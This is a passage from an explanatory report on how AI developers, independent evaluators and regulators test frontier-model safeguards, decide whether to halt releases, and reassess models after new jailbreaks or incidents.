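A developer's own test report is hard to trust unless someone independent checks it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get roughly the same access as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

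Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

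METR did have the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know METR's verdict and roughly what is missing, but can't check much of the reasoning. This problem would be harder to solve for a report on jailbreaks, because the details of an unrepaired jailbreak could help criminals as well as competitors.

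Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that the quality of an evaluation depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so it has an interest in the matter. But her point applies well to attacks on safeguards, where results depend heavily on the attacker's skill.

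All of this access is voluntary. Several companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, but that pledge is not law. OpenAI has supported two California bills, one to build a system of independent safety assessments and the other to set standards for AI auditors.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's framework forbids deploying a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until further safeguards reduce it enough. The company must also record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations. Above it, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company can require changes or halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign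 that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for more information on many other occasions. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that its misuse classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The article's headline combines this pause with the six-week delay to pretraining, but the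 two decisions concern different stages. The release pause has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers improve.

This is an unusually direct link between a safeguard's performance and a release date. The concern is understandable because Anthropic's own researchers had already found that an automated attack nearly always got past the company's deployed classifier. However, the passage that CyberScoop quotes doesn't give a score the classifiers must reach, so outsiders can't tell how far they fell short or whether the company ends the pause too soon.

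Neither the EU nor California requires developers to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model, but the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. In the United States, a government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a more regular system in which government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block both releases and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants the law to define the procedure so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block releases but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to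 settle them. The dispute over Fable 5 supports Lifland's view, since a clear procedure wouldn't have given the government and Anthropic a shared way to measure the jailbreak's severity.

### Operation, updates and retirement

A safeguard that was adequate at release may later become inadequate. For models covered by the EU Act, OpenAI's framework requires a new risk assessment and an updated report if the company has good reason to believe its original justification no longer holds. The framework's examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects the risks have changed.

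For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs updating. No update is needed if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

Suppose our Californian company has adopted the same rules and releases its model in January. In March, someone publishes a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's examples don't include a new jailbreak, but if the company accepted the risk because testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak, that reason no longer holds and the company should reassess. In May, it connects the model to users' email accounts. The model hasn't changed, but an attacker can now reach it by sending a message, so the company needs to test for prompt injection again. The six-month check is due in July. If the company plans to release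 a more capable model in August, it can skip the check, even though many customers may keep using the old model for months.

The exception for unchanged capabilities has a similar weakness. Attackers can improve while the model stays the same, as they did when UK AISI automated its search for universal jailbreaks, so a developer that waits for its own model to change could miss stronger attacks. OpenAI's broader rule about a failed justification should cover this case, but only if the company notices the new attack and accepts that it matters.

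OpenAI can learn of an incident from its monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Its response plan requires staff to judge how severe the incident is, find the root cause, contain the damage and work on a lasting repair. They then check whether the law requires a report. California gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but defines the term narrowly. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone uses it to cause harm would not normally qualify, so a developer could repair many serious weaknesses without telling the state.

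The publisher has its own reasons to retest. OWASP's guide recommends running the tests regularly and reviewing which attacks they include. It also suggests keeping attacks that the publisher has decided to tolerate, in case circumstances change. For example, an attack that makes the chatbot insult a rival author may seem unimportant now but matter once the publisher lets the chatbot post on social media.

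ETSI's requirements treat a major update as a new version of the model, which needs new security testing. This testing is voluntary for the chatbot. The EU Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as the applicant-ranking tool, undergoes a "substantial modification". The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and providers of recruitment tools usually carry it out themselves.

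When the company retires the model, it can switch off access and dispose of the weights and data securely, as ETSI recommends. It should keep the record of successful attacks, because the next model may have the same weaknesses, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. A developer can't retire an open-weight model this way once people have downloaded it.

### No agreed way to judge a safeguard

All these decisions require someone to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. In June 2026, the research organisation GovAI published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which concludes that there is no agreed way to judge this. Developers can't show convincingly that their safeguards work, compare them with those on other models, or establish how much stronger safeguards should become as models improve.

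The report makes seven recommendations, including that developers test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each kind of biological risk and for harmless prompts that the safeguards wrongly block. It also recommends that they report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterward. This reporting is important because a model can do well on a shared benchmark after its developer has trained it on similar prompts. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard covers part of this, but it doesn't measure whether jailbroken answers are correct.

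Another recommendation is to report separately on each major way of offering the model. A company might sell the same model through a filtered chatbot, a lightly filtered service for businesses, and a special programme for scientists. A single score for the model would give a hospital or government little information about the version it was buying.

Two recommendations deal with change over time. Developers should specify how they will strengthen their safeguards as a model becomes more helpful for biological work, even if it stays within the same capability tier. They should also explain how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge. A company could follow the second recommendation by publishing when it learned of a jailbreak, what it changed, and how the repaired system performed against new attacks.

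The last two concern legitimate research. Developers should offer vetted scientists access to abilities they block for the public, and oversee that access more closely to make up for the looser restrictions. This could reduce over-refusal for the people who suffer most from it, but it would also make a scientist's account valuable to an attacker who stole it.

The report also sketches "safeguard levels" that would judge filters, access controls and monitoring after release together to determine which attackers a system can withstand. These levels would fill a gap in frameworks that define levels only for capability. The sketch is preliminary, and most current evaluations cover only the safeguards around the model itself. Judging the safeguards together would be difficult because strictly banning abusive accounts might make up for a weak filter against a clumsy attacker, but not against one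 who needs only a single answer.

### What companies do in practice

METR's December 2025 comparison covers the safety policies of 12 companies. By then, 20 companies had joined a voluntary agreement, made in Seoul in 2024, to publish such policies.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model | 12 of 12 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 of 12 |
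| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 of 12 |

Every company promised safeguards, but a quarter of the policies set no conditions for stopping a deployment. These figures cover only written policies, and a company may do more or less than its policy requires. They also predate California's law, which took effect in January 2026.

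The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) used a panel of reviewers to grade AI companies' practices. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI laws. xAI failed despite having published a safety policy with conditions for halting deployment. These results suggest that neither a strict law nor a published policy guarantees good practice, but the grades cover much more than resistance to attack, so they can't show how thoroughly any of these companies tests its safeguards.

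Some researchers doubt that red teaming accomplishes much. Feffer and colleagues argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that companies and governments use the term for exercises with very different purposes, methods and consequences, and that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company could truthfully say that experts had tested its model even if it had only hired a few testers for a week, fixed whatever they found and released the model on the planned date.

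The best reply is that test results and safety reviews have delayed releases. Anthropic's pause was expensive, and Kolter described the delays at OpenAI under oath, which makes them harder to dismiss as publicity. The DeepSeek case showed that even routine tests can be useful. But the public rarely hears about tests that changed nothing, so nobody outside the companies knows how often red teaming affects a decision.

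Developers could answer the criticism more fully by stating, before testing begins, what result would delay a release. If a large developer put such a threshold in its published framework, California law would require the developer to comply with it.
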